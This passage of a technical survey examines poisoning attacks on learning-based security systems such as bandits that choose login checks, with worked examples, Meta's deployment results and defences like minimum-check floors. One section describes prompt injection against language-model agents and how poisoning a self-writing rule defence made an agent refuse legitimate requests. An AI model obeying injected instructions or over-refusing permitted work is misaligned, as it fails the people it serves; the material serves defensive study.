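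Their attack on contexts scales up the features and leaves the rewards unchanged. Suppose a session with context $x$ earns a reward of 0.90 on the strict check, but the learner records that reward with the context $2x$. The weights that fit this record are half as large as they should be, so the model predicts only 0.45 for the next ordinary session with context $x$. The attacker does this whenever the algorithm is about to choose an action outside the target set. Under this attack, LinUCB chose from the target set in at least 98% of rounds, compared with 27% to 31% without it. Thompson sampling was almost unaffected on artificial data, where it chose from the target set in 31% of rounds with the attack and 27% without it. On the film and joke ratings, the attack made it choose from the target set in more than 97% of rounds.

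A user can exaggerate some features, such as how often an account makes requests, but not all of them at once. The service itself records others, such as the account's age. Users may also misstate their context just to get better treatment now. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025) presents a form of Thompson sampling that removes this incentive. The method assumes that each user cares only about the current decision, so it does not cover someone who accepts a strict check today to weaken it for later sessions.

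Liu and Lai (2023), in *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, studied an attacker who swaps the action after the algorithm has chosen it. The learner then credits the result to the wrong action. Suppose the strict check is worth 0.90, the light check 0.80 and an outright block 0.40. Whenever the system orders the strict check, the attacker substitutes the light check 80% of the time and the block 20% of the time. The strict check's recorded average becomes

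$$0.8\times 0.80+0.2\times 0.40=0.72,$$

and the light check moves ahead. The attacker can only pass off real results under false names, so the method needs some action that is worse than the target. The number of swaps grows like $\log^2 T$ if the attacker knows the weights of every action, and like $\log^3 T$ if the attacker has to estimate them from the contexts, actions and rewards that pass by. In tests with ten actions and a million rounds, the algorithms chose the target in 82.5% to 98.2% of rounds, compared with 1.8% at most without an attack.

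Liu and Lai consider attacks on contexts the hardest to carry out, because the attacker must act before the learner chooses. For an ordinary user, however, contexts are the easiest to influence, because users prepare their own context before each session but cannot change which check the system issues.

*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) presents AdvBandit, an attack that also alters contexts. It targets neural contextual bandits, which predict rewards with a neural network instead of a linear model. The attacker does not need the rewards or the learner's parameters, but must see the true context of every option in each round and the option the learner picks. AdvBandit trains a model on recent observations to imitate the learner's choices, then uses that model to find small changes to the context that would make a poor option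 look attractive. A second bandit, run by the attacker, adjusts the balance between the attack's success and the risk of detection.

Telikani and Gandomi ran AdvBandit on restaurant ratings from Yelp, on MovieLens and on Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. Each run had 5,000 rounds with ten options, and the attack altered 200 of the rounds. On the Yelp data, 78.8% of attacks succeeded against NeuralUCB, 66.0% against a neural form of Thompson sampling and 53.4% against R-NeuralUCB, which is designed to withstand corrupted data. Across the neural algorithms, AdvBandit caused 2.8 times as much regret as earlier attacks.

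Much of this damage consists of wrong choices in the altered rounds themselves. Telikani and Gandomi prove a lower bound on the regret that grows with the number of altered rounds, and their proof treats the other rounds as normal operation. AdvBandit is therefore closer to an evasion attack that adapts as the learner changes than to an attack that permanently alters the learner's policy.

Garcelon and colleagues concede that placing an attacker between the users and the learner may hardly be feasible in practice, because authentication and encryption generally protect the connection. The table compares the access each attack needs with the closest thing an ordinary user could do.

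| Attack | What the attacker must see | What the attacker changes | Nearest equivalent for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | The algorithm and all stored data | Stored rewards | Behaving well in sessions like those of the target group |
| Garcelon and colleagues, on rewards | Each chosen action | Rewards in other people's sessions | Feigning failure in their own sessions |
| Garcelon and colleagues, on contexts | Each context and LinUCB's internal state | Contexts in other people's sessions | Exaggerating their own features |
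| Liu and Lai | Each context, action and reward | The action that reaches the user | None |
| Telikani and Gandomi | Each context and chosen action | Contexts in selected rounds | Disguising their own sessions, without seeing anyone else's |

The ten failed purchases in the shop example need less access than any attack in the table, but they rely on a very simple model.

### When cheap steering is impossible

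Even an attacker with full control of the context may be unable to make the system choose a particular action. Suppose each check has its own weights, and the light check's weights are the average of those of two other checks. Its prediction is then always the average of theirs, so in every context at least one of those two predictions is as high. Garcelon and colleagues show more generally that an attacker can make LinUCB choose a target action only if at least one plausible set of weights for that action is not a weighted average of plausible weights for the other actions.

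Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found a similar limit on steering what the system learns. They examined bandits in which all actions share one set of weights and each action has its own features. Their attacker sees each chosen action and can alter its reward, with the usual limit that the total change is a vanishing fraction of $T$. As in attacks on bandits without context, this limit prevents the attacker from continually altering the target's own rewards, so the learner's prediction for the target ends up correct. False rewards can change the weights only at right angles to the target's features, without changing this prediction.

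An example adapted from theirs shows the consequence. A service describes each check by the device it needs (1 for a phone, −1 for a security key, 0 for neither) and by its strength:

- the light check is $(0,1)$;
- the texted code is $(1,2)$;
- the security key, which few customers own, is $(-1,2)$.

Both true weights are 0.3, so the checks earn 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3.

If the service offers only the light check and the texted code, steering takes little effort. The attacker lowers the code's rewards to what they would be if the device weight were −0.4. The code's predicted reward then falls to $0.6-0.4=0.2$, below the light check's correct prediction of 0.3, so the light check ranks first.

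If the service also offers the security key, an attacker can't steer these users to the light check while its genuine rewards hold the strength weight at 0.3. For any device weight $w$, the code's prediction is $0.6+w$ and the key's is $0.6-w$, so lowering the code's prediction raises the key's by the same amount. The two always add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is 0.6 or more, which is twice the light check's prediction.

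For the general case, let $\tilde x$ be the target's features, $\theta_\parallel$ the part of the true weights that points in the direction of $\tilde x$, and $\theta_\perp$ the part that the attacker can change. Wang and colleagues solve

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta_\perp}\ &\epsilon\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\tilde x^\top\theta_\parallel\ \ge\ \epsilon+x_a^\top(\theta_\parallel+\theta_\perp)\ \text{ for every other action } a,\\ &\tilde x^\top\theta_\perp=0,\qquad \|\theta_\parallel+\theta_\perp\|\le 1.\end{aligned}$$

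The first condition puts the target ahead of every other action by a margin $\epsilon$, and the last keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. An attacker can steer the decision with a small total change to the rewards if and only if the best margin is positive. If the margin is zero or negative, as in the example with all three checks, where it is −0.3, even plain LinUCB withstands every attack of this size. If it is positive, an attacker who does not know the weights can first estimate them and then steer LinUCB with a total change of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

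This result does not protect Meta's system, which trains a separate model for each response. False results for the texted code would leave the predictions for all other responses unchanged. Wang and colleagues identify the same weakness in any bandit with separate weights for each action, and prove that an attacker can always steer bandits without context with little manipulation.

The same protection prevents the model in the example from ranking the light check first while the strength weight is positive, even if honest customers do best with that check. The theorem does not cover an attacker who supplies a fixed share of all sessions, since the total change to the rewards then grows in proportion to $T$. In the example, such an attacker would also fail if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the strength weight can't fall below zero. In other cases the operator would need a separate argument.

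*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to sequences of decisions, such as a check at login followed by another at payment. It models these as a linear Markov decision process, in which each action affects both the reward and the next situation the system faces, and both effects are linear in the features. The attacker's target is a whole policy. The attacker must leave the rewards unchanged wherever the system follows that policy, and must make every departure from it look worse once later rewards are counted. A similar optimisation finds the largest margin by which this is possible. If the margin is positive, a vanishing total change is enough; otherwise, a successful attack on a standard learner needs a total change that grows in proportion to time. With only one decision, the condition reduces to that of Wang and colleagues.

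Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested these predictions on three simulated control tasks, including making a two-legged robot run and balancing a pendulum. The tasks are not linear, so they first trained linear approximations of them. For each task, they attacked 100 approximations that the condition classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. The attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of the vulnerable ones and failed on 88% to 93% of the robust ones. But the approximations varied between training runs, so the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for the original task.

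Both conditions assume an attacker who can rewrite the reward in any session, which is more than a user with their own accounts can do. If that attacker can't steer the system to a target with little manipulation, neither can the user. An operator could calculate the margin for their own model, but would have to repeat the calculation whenever the list of checks changed. In the example, withdrawing the security key is enough to let the attacker steer the system to the light check with little manipulation.

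## What running and tested systems show

The results so far come from formulas, simulations and replayed logs. There is less evidence from security bandits used on real users, and most of it comes from Meta, whose engineers tested their system on Instagram and Facebook in 2023. Nobody is known to have tried to poison the system during those tests, but most of the accounts it learned from were automated, and two incidents show how its choices change with the feedback it receives.

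### Meta's experiments

In both main experiments, Wilson and colleagues took a random sample of accounts that an automation classifier had flagged and assigned each one to a control or test group with equal probability. Hand-written rules chose the response in the control group, and the bandit chose it in the test group. The Instagram experiment ran for 14 days, from 25 September to 8 October 2023. The Facebook experiment ran for 58 days, from 7 August to 3 October, and its results cover the last 14 days.

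| | Instagram, rules | Instagram, bandit | Facebook, rules | Facebook, bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 546,289 | 545,949 | 495,083 | 494,724 |
| Weighted scraping requests per account | 16,700 | 6,830 | 3,540 | 3,380 |
| Days active per account | 2.94 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Days with a bug report, per 1,000 accounts | 2.50 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

Weighted scraping was 59% lower with the bandit on Instagram and 4.5% lower on Facebook. The Instagram result is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the Facebook result only just meets the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.04). Days active rose slightly on Instagram, and the other changes in the two cost metrics could be due to chance.

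Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap between Instagram and Facebook partly to the rules that the bandit replaced. Instagram had used simple threshold rules, whereas Facebook's rules disabled accounts that were new, had a high abuse score or had recently gone through the recovery procedure, and sent the rest through that procedure. The engineers also did much less tuning on Facebook. The 59% therefore depends as much on Instagram's old rules as on the bandit.

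The experiments show that a bandit can learn useful responses from a population of mostly automated accounts. They would not necessarily reveal poisoning, because the metric used to evaluate the bandit was also part of its reward. A scraper who switched to a tool that the analysts' patterns didn't cover would have improved both the reward and the experiment's result.

In another test, engineers added a response on Facebook that ends an account's sessions and then allows only one at a time. The bandit's use of it swung widely until around day 31, and during that time the test group made more automated requests and spent less time on the site than the control group. Over the last five days, 25 to 29 August 2023, with more than a million accounts in each group, the new response reduced automated requests by 3.0% without a significant change in time spent. An attacker's sessions would influence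 the bandit most during such an early period, when it has few results from honest users.

### A broken check and a beaten one

One Instagram check asked account owners to upload photos of their face. It had worked well against automated accounts until engineers accidentally introduced a bug that prevented some users from completing it. The check's recorded cost rose, presumably because those users could not use their accounts. Daily retraining then changed the model's weights, and within two days of the bug's discovery the bandit had stopped choosing the check, with no intervention from engineers.

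The incident shows that feedback alone can cause a bandit to drop a check that had been working. A record of accounts doing badly after the check was enough, without a fault report or anyone's approval, and an attacker can make their own accounts do badly. But the cause here was a fault that could affect any user, whereas an attacker controls only some of the accounts. Wilson and colleagues do not report what share of accounts got stuck, so the incident cannot be used to estimate how many hostile accounts would have the same effect. They also do not report whether the bandit resumed the check after the repair, which would have shown how long a bad record lasts in a system that favours recent data.

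The second incident involved an Instagram warning notice that blocks an account's requests until the user acknowledges it. In an experiment from 24 March to 6 April 2023, with about 804,000 accounts in each group, adding the notice to the bandit's options cut weighted scraping by 15% and did not significantly change the time people spent on Instagram. The bandit chose the notice 13% of the time. The engineers then enlarged the test group, and between 25 April and 8 May the bandit chose the notice only 4% of the time. Their analysis found that some abusive accounts had resumed traffic almost immediately after the notice appeared, because some scrapers had learned to get past it.

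The bandit responded properly here because the scrapers could not hide what they did after passing the check. The system counted requests that matched patterns analysts had written, so it did not depend on users' reports. People rarely know that someone has scraped their profile, so a system that relied on their complaints would probably have kept treating the warning as effective. The scrapers also did not try to keep the bandit using the check they had beaten. They started scraping at once, which showed that the check had failed to stop them.

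Wilson and colleagues also report that weighted scraping fell by 24% between 6 April and 8 May, and they attribute the drop to their changes. The comparison has no control group, so other causes are possible.

### Two adaptive defences tested without an attack on the learning

Other adaptive defences have faced attackers only in controlled tests. In *Aura-CAPTCHA*, Chandra, Manhas and colleagues (2025) describe a CAPTCHA that combines pictures with sound and adjusts its difficulty. It uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. The situation is the user's recent success rate, the variation in their response times and a suspicion score, and the action is a difficulty level. The reward is +1 for a correct answer within the time limit, −1 for a wrong or late one and 0 for an ambiguous interaction. The system makes puzzles harder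 when behaviour looks mechanical and easier when a person seems to be struggling.

Chandra and colleagues tested 500 people, who passed on the first attempt 92.8% of the time and took 5.6 seconds on average. They also tested four automated solvers. An image-recognition network succeeded 18.4% of the time, an object detector 31.2%, a speech recogniser that used only the audio 42.3%, and GPT-4o operating a browser 58.6%. None of the solvers failed on purpose to get easier puzzles, and the paper does not list this possibility among its limitations.

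A bot could exploit the adaptation by failing a few puzzles so that the system treats it as a struggling person and gives it an easier one. This is evasion, because the system would respond the same way even if it had stopped learning. The bot could also change the scores themselves, which is interaction poisoning.

If people pass a hard puzzle at the measured rate, its average reward is $0.928-0.072\approx 0.86$. If each new result replaces a tenth of the old score, and we ignore future rewards, three deliberate failures in a row lower the score from 0.86 to 0.35. The system would then favour easier puzzles in that situation until enough good results on the hard one restored its score. How far the damage would spread depends on whether all users share one set of scores, which Chandra and colleagues do not specify. The reward is the same whether a person or a bot solves the puzzle, so a bot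 that solves easy puzzles raises their scores.

A second system, *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025), uses a bandit to protect federated learning. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to a server, which combines them. Malicious participants can send harmful changes, so a bandit algorithm, LinUCB, chose how the server combined the changes in each round. It could choose plain averaging (which gives no protection), the median of each value, or Krum (which keeps the single change closest to its neighbours). The context was statistics on how much the changes varied in size, how well they agreed in direction, and how large their average was. The reward was the gain in accuracy on a small test set held by the server, minus a penalty for the computation the method used.

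Haque and colleagues simulated 20 participants, five of them malicious, training a model to classify images. In the "stealth" version of the attack, the malicious participants matched the average size of the honest changes, so that statistic gave no warning. The bandit then chose plain averaging, which provides no defence, in 92% to 94% of rounds, though Haque and colleagues describe its policy as conservative. They also say that giving computing cost more weight makes the bandit more cautious. Plain averaging has a cost of 0.1, the median 0.4 and Krum 0.8, so a higher weight should favour the undefended option. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 2.0 did not make the bandit use the protective methods more.

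Judged by its reward, the bandit chose well. It reached 38.8% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for plain averaging, 33.3% for the median and 21.4% for Krum. Haque and colleagues regard the averaged model as compromised, but their accuracy figures cannot show this, and they report no separate measure of the damage. The attackers were trying to corrupt the shared model, not the bandit's policy. But if the model was compromised, the outcome was what a poisoner would want, because the reward did not measure the harm. Haque and colleagues did not test adversaries who manipulate several of the statistics at once, which they leave to future work.

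### Defences that learn from attacks on language-model agents

Researchers have tested attacks on how newer defences for language-model agents learn. These agents read documents and use tools on a person's behalf. One danger is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. The defences learn from hostile sessions, as bandit-based systems do, but they are not bandits because they write their own rules or notes instead of choosing from a fixed list.

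In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges the record of each task after the agent finishes. If it finds harm, the system writes a rule about what to check next time. In later tasks, the system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, this cut the success rate of attacks from 49.0% to 0.42%. Le and colleagues also tested two automated attackers that kept revising their prompts after each refusal. The success rate fell from 98% to 17.8% for one and from 50% to 7.8% for the other. However, both attackers were trying to get a harmful request accepted, and the main experiments did not include an attacker who tried to corrupt the rules.

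One of their tests compared continued learning with learning that stopped after the first 100 requests. With no defence, one of these attackers succeeded on 23.4% of the harmful requests it tried. Its success rate was 13.4% when learning stopped and 9.4% when it continued. In this test, stopping the learning could have ended an operator's exposure to later poisoning, but the attacker's success rate would have been four percentage points higher.

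In November 2026, Noor and Jiang tested whether an attacker could poison a defence that writes its own rules, in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. They let one prompt injection succeed against an agent in a simulated workplace chat. The defence correctly judged the episode harmful, but the rule it wrote was too broad and also covered ordinary requests of the same type. The agent's success rate on such requests fell from 100% to 36%, and to 52% in a second batch of runs. In every run, the agent refused at least one legitimate request. Performance on unrelated tasks did not change, and the original attack stayed blocked. The success rate recovered to between 60% and 65% as honest use accumulated, but the rule remained in memory.

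The attack works only if the agent first falls for the injection. Three of the five models that Noor and Jiang examined resisted it, which left the defence nothing to learn from. Five more direct attempts to corrupt the defence also failed. In one, the researchers placed false evidence of harm in text that the agent read. This did not fool the judge in any of ten cases, because the judge relied on the agent's actions rather than claims in the text. Meta's count of scraping is robust for a similar reason.

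Overly broad rules can also arise without an attacker. Le and colleagues describe an honest task that required paying an investigator through a hidden web service. The judge marked such tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar ones. Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. Showing the rule-writing model a matching legitimate request raised the success rate from 52% to 82%, and testing each new rule on legitimate requests before storing it raised the rate to 88%. With a second agent, the first remedy worked better, and neither fully restored normal service for either agent.

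In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how poisoning affects their own defence, which stores notes that pair the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless one. In the first test, the attacker controlled only the feedback from which the system writes these notes. At a poisoning rate of 20%, trying to get harmful requests accepted raised their success rate from 2.1% to 2.5%, while trying to get harmless requests refused raised the refusal rate from 10.8% to 15.4%. In the second test, the attacker could write directly into the memory, which an ordinary user cannot do. The refusal rate rose to 32.1%, but at most 2.5% of harmful requests got through.

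Poisoning tightened both defences much more than it weakened them, partly because of their designs. Le and colleagues' system stores only episodes that its judge classifies as harmful, so good behaviour leaves nothing in its memory that could relax a rule. MEMBRANE can store reasons to allow a request, but the model that decides treats them as background information and can overrule them. A bandit that chooses between checks has neither safeguard, because every well-behaved session on the light check counts directly in that check's favour. The failed attempts to weaken these defences are therefore poor evidence that a bandit would withstand similar attempts.

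Agents that learn to do ordinary tasks rather than security work have a related weakness. *OEP* (2026) shows that lessons that are correct in the situation where an agent learned them can cause harm when it applies them elsewhere. The idea comes from clean-label poisoning.

### The missing public case

There appears to be no public case of users poisoning a security bandit. Wilson and colleagues give the fullest account of such a system in use, and they neither report an attempt nor discuss the possibility.

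Attackers may have had few targets so far because bandit-based security systems are new. Some developers also avoid letting their systems learn from live decisions. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for E-Commerce Order Fraud Evaluation* (2022) calls live learning undesirable where stakes are high and presents a system trained on past logs instead, tested only in a simulated shop. Training on logs slows attackers down but does not keep them out, because the logs also record customers' behaviour.

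The closest documented cases are older and involve filters and detectors that sort items into harmful and harmless. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, 2017) examines how someone could use spam filters to manipulate online elections, and cites attacks on statistical spam filters from 2004. The attacks on Polygraph and Autograph date from before 2010. Data poisoning was familiar enough by the time of *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) that the paper lists it as one of three main types of attack on classifiers.

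Most of these were demonstrations by researchers, but the attempts to train Gmail's spam filter came from real attackers. They involved millions of emails, which made them easy to notice. Users can also notice when a spam filter has been poisoned, because they find spam in their inboxes. If a bandit shows a thief a CAPTCHA when a texted code would have stopped the theft, the victim notices the theft but not the bandit's choice.

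The operator might not notice the poisoning. A bandit's choices change all the time for legitimate reasons, and Meta, for example, saw a month of unstable results with a new check. A shift towards lighter checks may even look like progress, since fewer customers give up and the fraud reports come later. Overall averages can also hide a change that affects one small group. Wilson and colleagues note that Meta's system may treat heavy but honest users too harshly, and that these users are too few to affect the overall cost metrics. An attacker who obtained lenient treatment for an equally small group could be just as hard to detect.

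Misleading records may be impossible to trace later to the accounts that supplied them. Meta's engineers deleted all data that identified users within 90 days of collecting it, which protects privacy but would also remove the link to those accounts. In Ant International's payment figures, about 6% of the recorded fraud was reported more than 90 days after the payment. A payment company with the same deletion rule would have lost the link before those reports arrived.

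An operator who found such an attack would have reasons to keep quiet. A useful description would show other attackers which behaviour changes the system's choices, and the operator might not yet have a fix. The attackers would also have used valid accounts and requests, so there might be no break-in of the kind that companies have to report.

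## Defences that limit or randomise the choice of check

An operator can limit the effect of poisoning without identifying any hostile sessions. The operator can decide in advance which checks the system may choose from, and can randomise part of the choice.

### What a floor guarantees

A floor is a minimum check that the operator sets for a class of sessions and that the learner cannot go below. For a session with context $x$, the operator draws up a list $F(x)$ of permitted actions. Let $h(a)$ be the average harm that a hostile session does after action $a$. Whatever feedback the learner has received, the average harm from a hostile session is then at most

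$$\max_{a\in F(x)} h(a).$$

The learner can only choose actions on the list, so its choice can do no more harm than the weakest of them. This limit doesn't depend on feedback, so an attacker cannot get past it by supplying more feedback.

Suppose a service has 10,000 honest logins a day, 1,000 of them from devices it has not seen before. The light check is a personal question, and no honest users give up when they get it. The strict check is a phone prompt, and 10% of honest users give up. An attacker with phished passwords makes 100 attempts a day, all from new devices. The light check stops 10% of these attempts and the strict check stops 94%, similar to the rates Doerfler and colleagues measured for the weakest knowledge questions and for checks that use the owner's device. The attacker has already poisoned the learner, so it favours the light check for all logins.

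| | Accounts stolen per day | Honest users who give up per day |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 90 | 0 |
| Strict check as the floor for new devices | 6 | 100 |
| Strict check as the floor for all logins | 6 | 1,000 |

The limit applies to each session, so an attacker who made 1,000 attempts a day would still steal 60 accounts. The service also needs to limit the number of attempts.

Which permitted check is weakest depends on the attacker. If the list contains a CAPTCHA and a texted code, the CAPTCHA is weaker against an attacker with software that solves it, even if customers find it more annoying than the code. The operator therefore has to rate the checks against the most capable attacker it expects.

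The class of sessions also has to depend on something the attacker cannot easily change. If the floor applies to payments above €100, an attacker can make payments of €99, and a floor for new devices does not stop malware on the victim's own computer. If a classifier decides which sessions fall under the floor and learns from the same users as the bandit, an attacker can poison the classifier instead. It is safer to attach the floor to what the user is trying to do, such as changing a password or adding a new payee, because a thief often needs to do those things.

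The Reserve Bank of India (2025) requires two authentication factors for all digital payments but does not prescribe which ones. Most providers use a texted code as the additional factor. Card issuers and banks had until 1 April 2026 to comply and, according to the Reserve Bank of India's press release, may add risk-based checks "beyond the minimum two-factor authentication". An attacker who poisoned an Indian issuer's bandit could at most remove the added checks. The two required factors would remain, but they would be only as strong as the texted code, which a thief can sometimes trick the cardholder into revealing.

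### What a floor costs

Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, give formulas for the expected cost of each response. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is an impostor, $c_{FA}$ the cost of accepting an impostor, $c_{FR}$ the cost of turning away a customer, $c_{CH}$ the friction of a check, and $\rho$ the probability that the check gives the right result. Then

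$$\begin{aligned}\text{accept:}\quad & p\,c_{FA}\\ \text{reject:}\quad & (1-p)\,c_{FR}\\ \text{check:}\quad & c_{CH}+p(1-\rho)\,c_{FA}+(1-p)(1-\rho)\,c_{FR}.\end{aligned}$$

These formulas can give the cost of the floor for new devices. The login example needs two values of $\rho$, because the strict check stops 94% of hijackers but lets only 90% of customers through. Suppose a stolen account costs the service €200, a customer who gives up costs €5, and the friction of each strict check costs €0.10.

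On a quiet day with one hijacking attempt, the light check costs about €180 in expected theft. The strict check costs about €612, of which €500 comes from customers who give up, so the floor adds about €430. On a day with 100 attempts, the light check costs €18,000 and the strict check €1,810, so the floor saves about €16,200 if the learner would otherwise have stayed with the light check. The floor breaks even at about ten such days a year. Extending it to known devices would cost another €5,400 a day and stop none of the attempts in the example.

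An operator must estimate these costs, which Khadka and Das concede may be difficult. They suggest measuring how many customers a check drives away with controlled tests. They have not yet tried their model on real payments. They also recommend considering the mean loss in the worst few percent of cases as well as the overall average, because a few large breaches can account for most of the money lost. This strengthens the case for floors on rare but expensive actions, such as emptying an account.

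Khadka and Das note that a designer can write privacy rules either as hard constraints or as penalties in the cost. An operator can enforce minimum checks in the same two ways. If the operator adds a €1 penalty to the cost of the light check, poisoned feedback that makes the check look €2 cheaper outweighs the penalty. A hard constraint removes the light check from the list of options, so the system cannot choose it however cheap it appears.

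### How to write a minimum check down

*A Requirement-Based Framework for Engineering Adaptive Authentication* (Hassan, Alnour and colleagues, 2026) shows how designers can specify such choices without any learning. They score, from 0 to 1, how likely each circumstance makes an attack, how much each authentication method reduces that likelihood and how much harm the attack would do. The risk of an attack is its remaining likelihood multiplied by its harm, and the total risk is the highest risk of any single attack. A solver program then finds the method with the highest average score for security, usability, performance and low risk.

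Hassan and colleagues tested the framework on three traffic and three hospital scenarios. For a doctor prescribing medicine from an unknown location at an unusual hour, it selected a smartcard and a fingerprint. For a doctor using a shared tablet in an emergency department, it selected only the smartcard, because speed mattered more. Each choice took from about a third of a second to four and a half seconds.

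The framework rules out methods that cannot work, such as face recognition in poor light, but it has no minimum level of security. A method can make up for weak security with convenience. Suppose someone requests patient records over a connection where impersonation has a likelihood of 0.8 and would do harm of 0.9. A password reduces the likelihood by 0.3, so the risk is $0.5\times 0.9=0.45$. A digital certificate reduces it by 0.7, so the risk is 0.09. If the scores for security, usability and performance are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 for the password and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for the certificate, the averages are

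$$\frac{0.4+0.8+0.9+0.55}{4}\approx 0.66\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.8+0.5+0.3+0.91}{4}\approx 0.63.$$

The solver picks the password. If the designers add a rule that total risk may not exceed 0.2, it has to pick the certificate instead. This rule sets a floor on security and takes only one more line in a model that already handles constraints.

Because the scores come from experts, users cannot poison them through their behaviour. An attacker could still misrepresent the circumstances, for example by making a session look like an emergency. Hassan and colleagues consider the reliance on expert judgement a weakness and plan to estimate the scores from authentication logs. That might make the scores more accurate, but if the minimum itself depended on the logs, attackers could gradually lower it.

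### Conservative bandits

Several kinds of bandit algorithm come with limits that resemble floors, but the learner checks those limits against its own records.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, had in mind a company that wants to try new options without losing more than a small part of its current revenue. The company has a default action, numbered 0, and chooses a tolerance $\alpha$. At every time $t$, the learner's total reward must satisfy

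$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s(a_s)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s(0).$$

The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget. In each round, their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following:

1. It finds the action that UCB would choose.
2. It calculates a cautious estimate of what the budget would be after that action, using the lower end of each action's confidence interval.
3. If the estimate is not negative, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default, which adds to the budget.

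Suppose the strict check is the default, with an average reward of 0.90, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Each strict check then adds 0.09 to the budget. The algorithm has no results for the light check at first and has to allow for a reward of zero, so the first light check could use up 0.81. The algorithm therefore needs nine strict checks before it can try a light one. As results come in and the confidence intervals narrow, it can try the light check more often. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the worst-case regret. A simpler method, which saves up enough budget at the start and then runs ordinary UCB, multiplies that regret by about $1/(\alpha\times 0.90)$, or 11 in this example.

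Wu and colleagues prove that the limit holds with high probability, but the proof assumes that each action has a fixed average reward and that the confidence intervals contain it. An attacker can make both assumptions false. In the earlier example, hostile users supplied 20% of the sessions and lowered the strict check's recorded average to 0.72. If the learner estimates the default's reward from those records, the minimum falls from 0.81 to about 0.65. Thieves could then reduce the light check's true reward to 0.68, which is above the lowered minimum but 0.13 per session below the intended one.

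The basic version of the algorithm does better because it takes the default's average as known. If the operator measures that average once, in a supervised trial, and enters it as a constant, feigned failures on the strict check no longer lower the minimum. The attacker then has to make the light check appear to average above 0.90, which required more than half of all sessions in the earlier example. Late fraud reports would reduce the share needed.

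A newer version, in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), applies the limit to every choice instead of the running total. Each chosen action must be worth at least $1-\alpha$ times a known baseline. With the strict check as the baseline and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the light check's true average of 0.80 just misses the minimum of 0.81. But the learner has to estimate that average, and if well-behaved hostile sessions supply 5% of the light check's results, the estimate rises to 0.81 and the learner may use the light check. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, the minimum is 0.882 and the attacker must supply 41% of the results. A stricter limit therefore forces the attacker to supply more sessions, whereas a floor excludes the light check however many the attacker supplies.

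### Budgets that cap the cost to users

Meta's system also has limits, but they restrict how harsh it can be. Wilson and colleagues define its task as choosing actions for all accounts to

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & \text{total abuse}\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \text{total cost}_j\le B_j\ \text{ for every type of cost } j,\end{aligned}$$

where the budget $B_j$ might cap the number of legitimate posts that the system blocks. They measure all costs relative to taking no action, so "no action" on every account has a cost of zero and always satisfies the budgets. This is useful to the engineers, because it guarantees that the problem has a solution. It also means that the budgets cannot prevent a drift towards leniency.

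Other bandits with cost limits share this property. *Safety by Design* (2026) studies actions that vary in size, such as doses, and requires each round's actual cost to stay below a threshold with high probability. Its zero action is always safe because it costs nothing. In security, doing nothing causes no friction but can be the most dangerous choice.

In Meta's system, only the aim of reducing abuse works against leniency. The engineers treat an unused budget as a sign that the system is too lenient. An automatic controller looks for weights that reduce predicted abuse within the budgets, but the predictions come from past feedback. If poisoned records make a light response appear to stop as much abuse as a strict one, the controller has no basis for using more of the budget.

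An attacker could use the budgets to weaken the system. The controller tests different weights on a sample of the previous day's accounts, using the learned models to predict how much of each budget each setting would use. If the budget allows 500 complaints a day and the models predict one complaint for every 100 strict checks, the system can order 50,000 strict checks. Suppose 500 of those go to hostile accounts that always complain. The recorded complaint rate then roughly doubles, and once the models have learned this, the controller can order only about 25,000 strict checks. The other 25,000 accounts get a lighter check, and most of them do not belong to the attacker.

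Adding a floor to such a system can make its budgets impossible to meet, because the system can no longer choose "no action" for accounts that must receive at least a CAPTCHA. An attacker could cause this by creating many accounts in the class that the floor covers. The operator must decide beforehand whether the floor or the budgets take priority. A floor that is dropped whenever the budget runs out guarantees nothing, so it is best not to count the minimum checks against the budget.

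### Limits that the learner has to discover

Besides budgets, one could set a limit on abuse, for example that fraud must stay below 5% of sessions. The learner would have to find out from experience how much fraud each check lets through. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies limits of this kind when the underlying rates can change. It measures the change by $C$, the total distance between the rates in each round and the fixed rates that fit them best. When the learner sees only the results of its own choices, the total violation of the limits over $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt T+C$.

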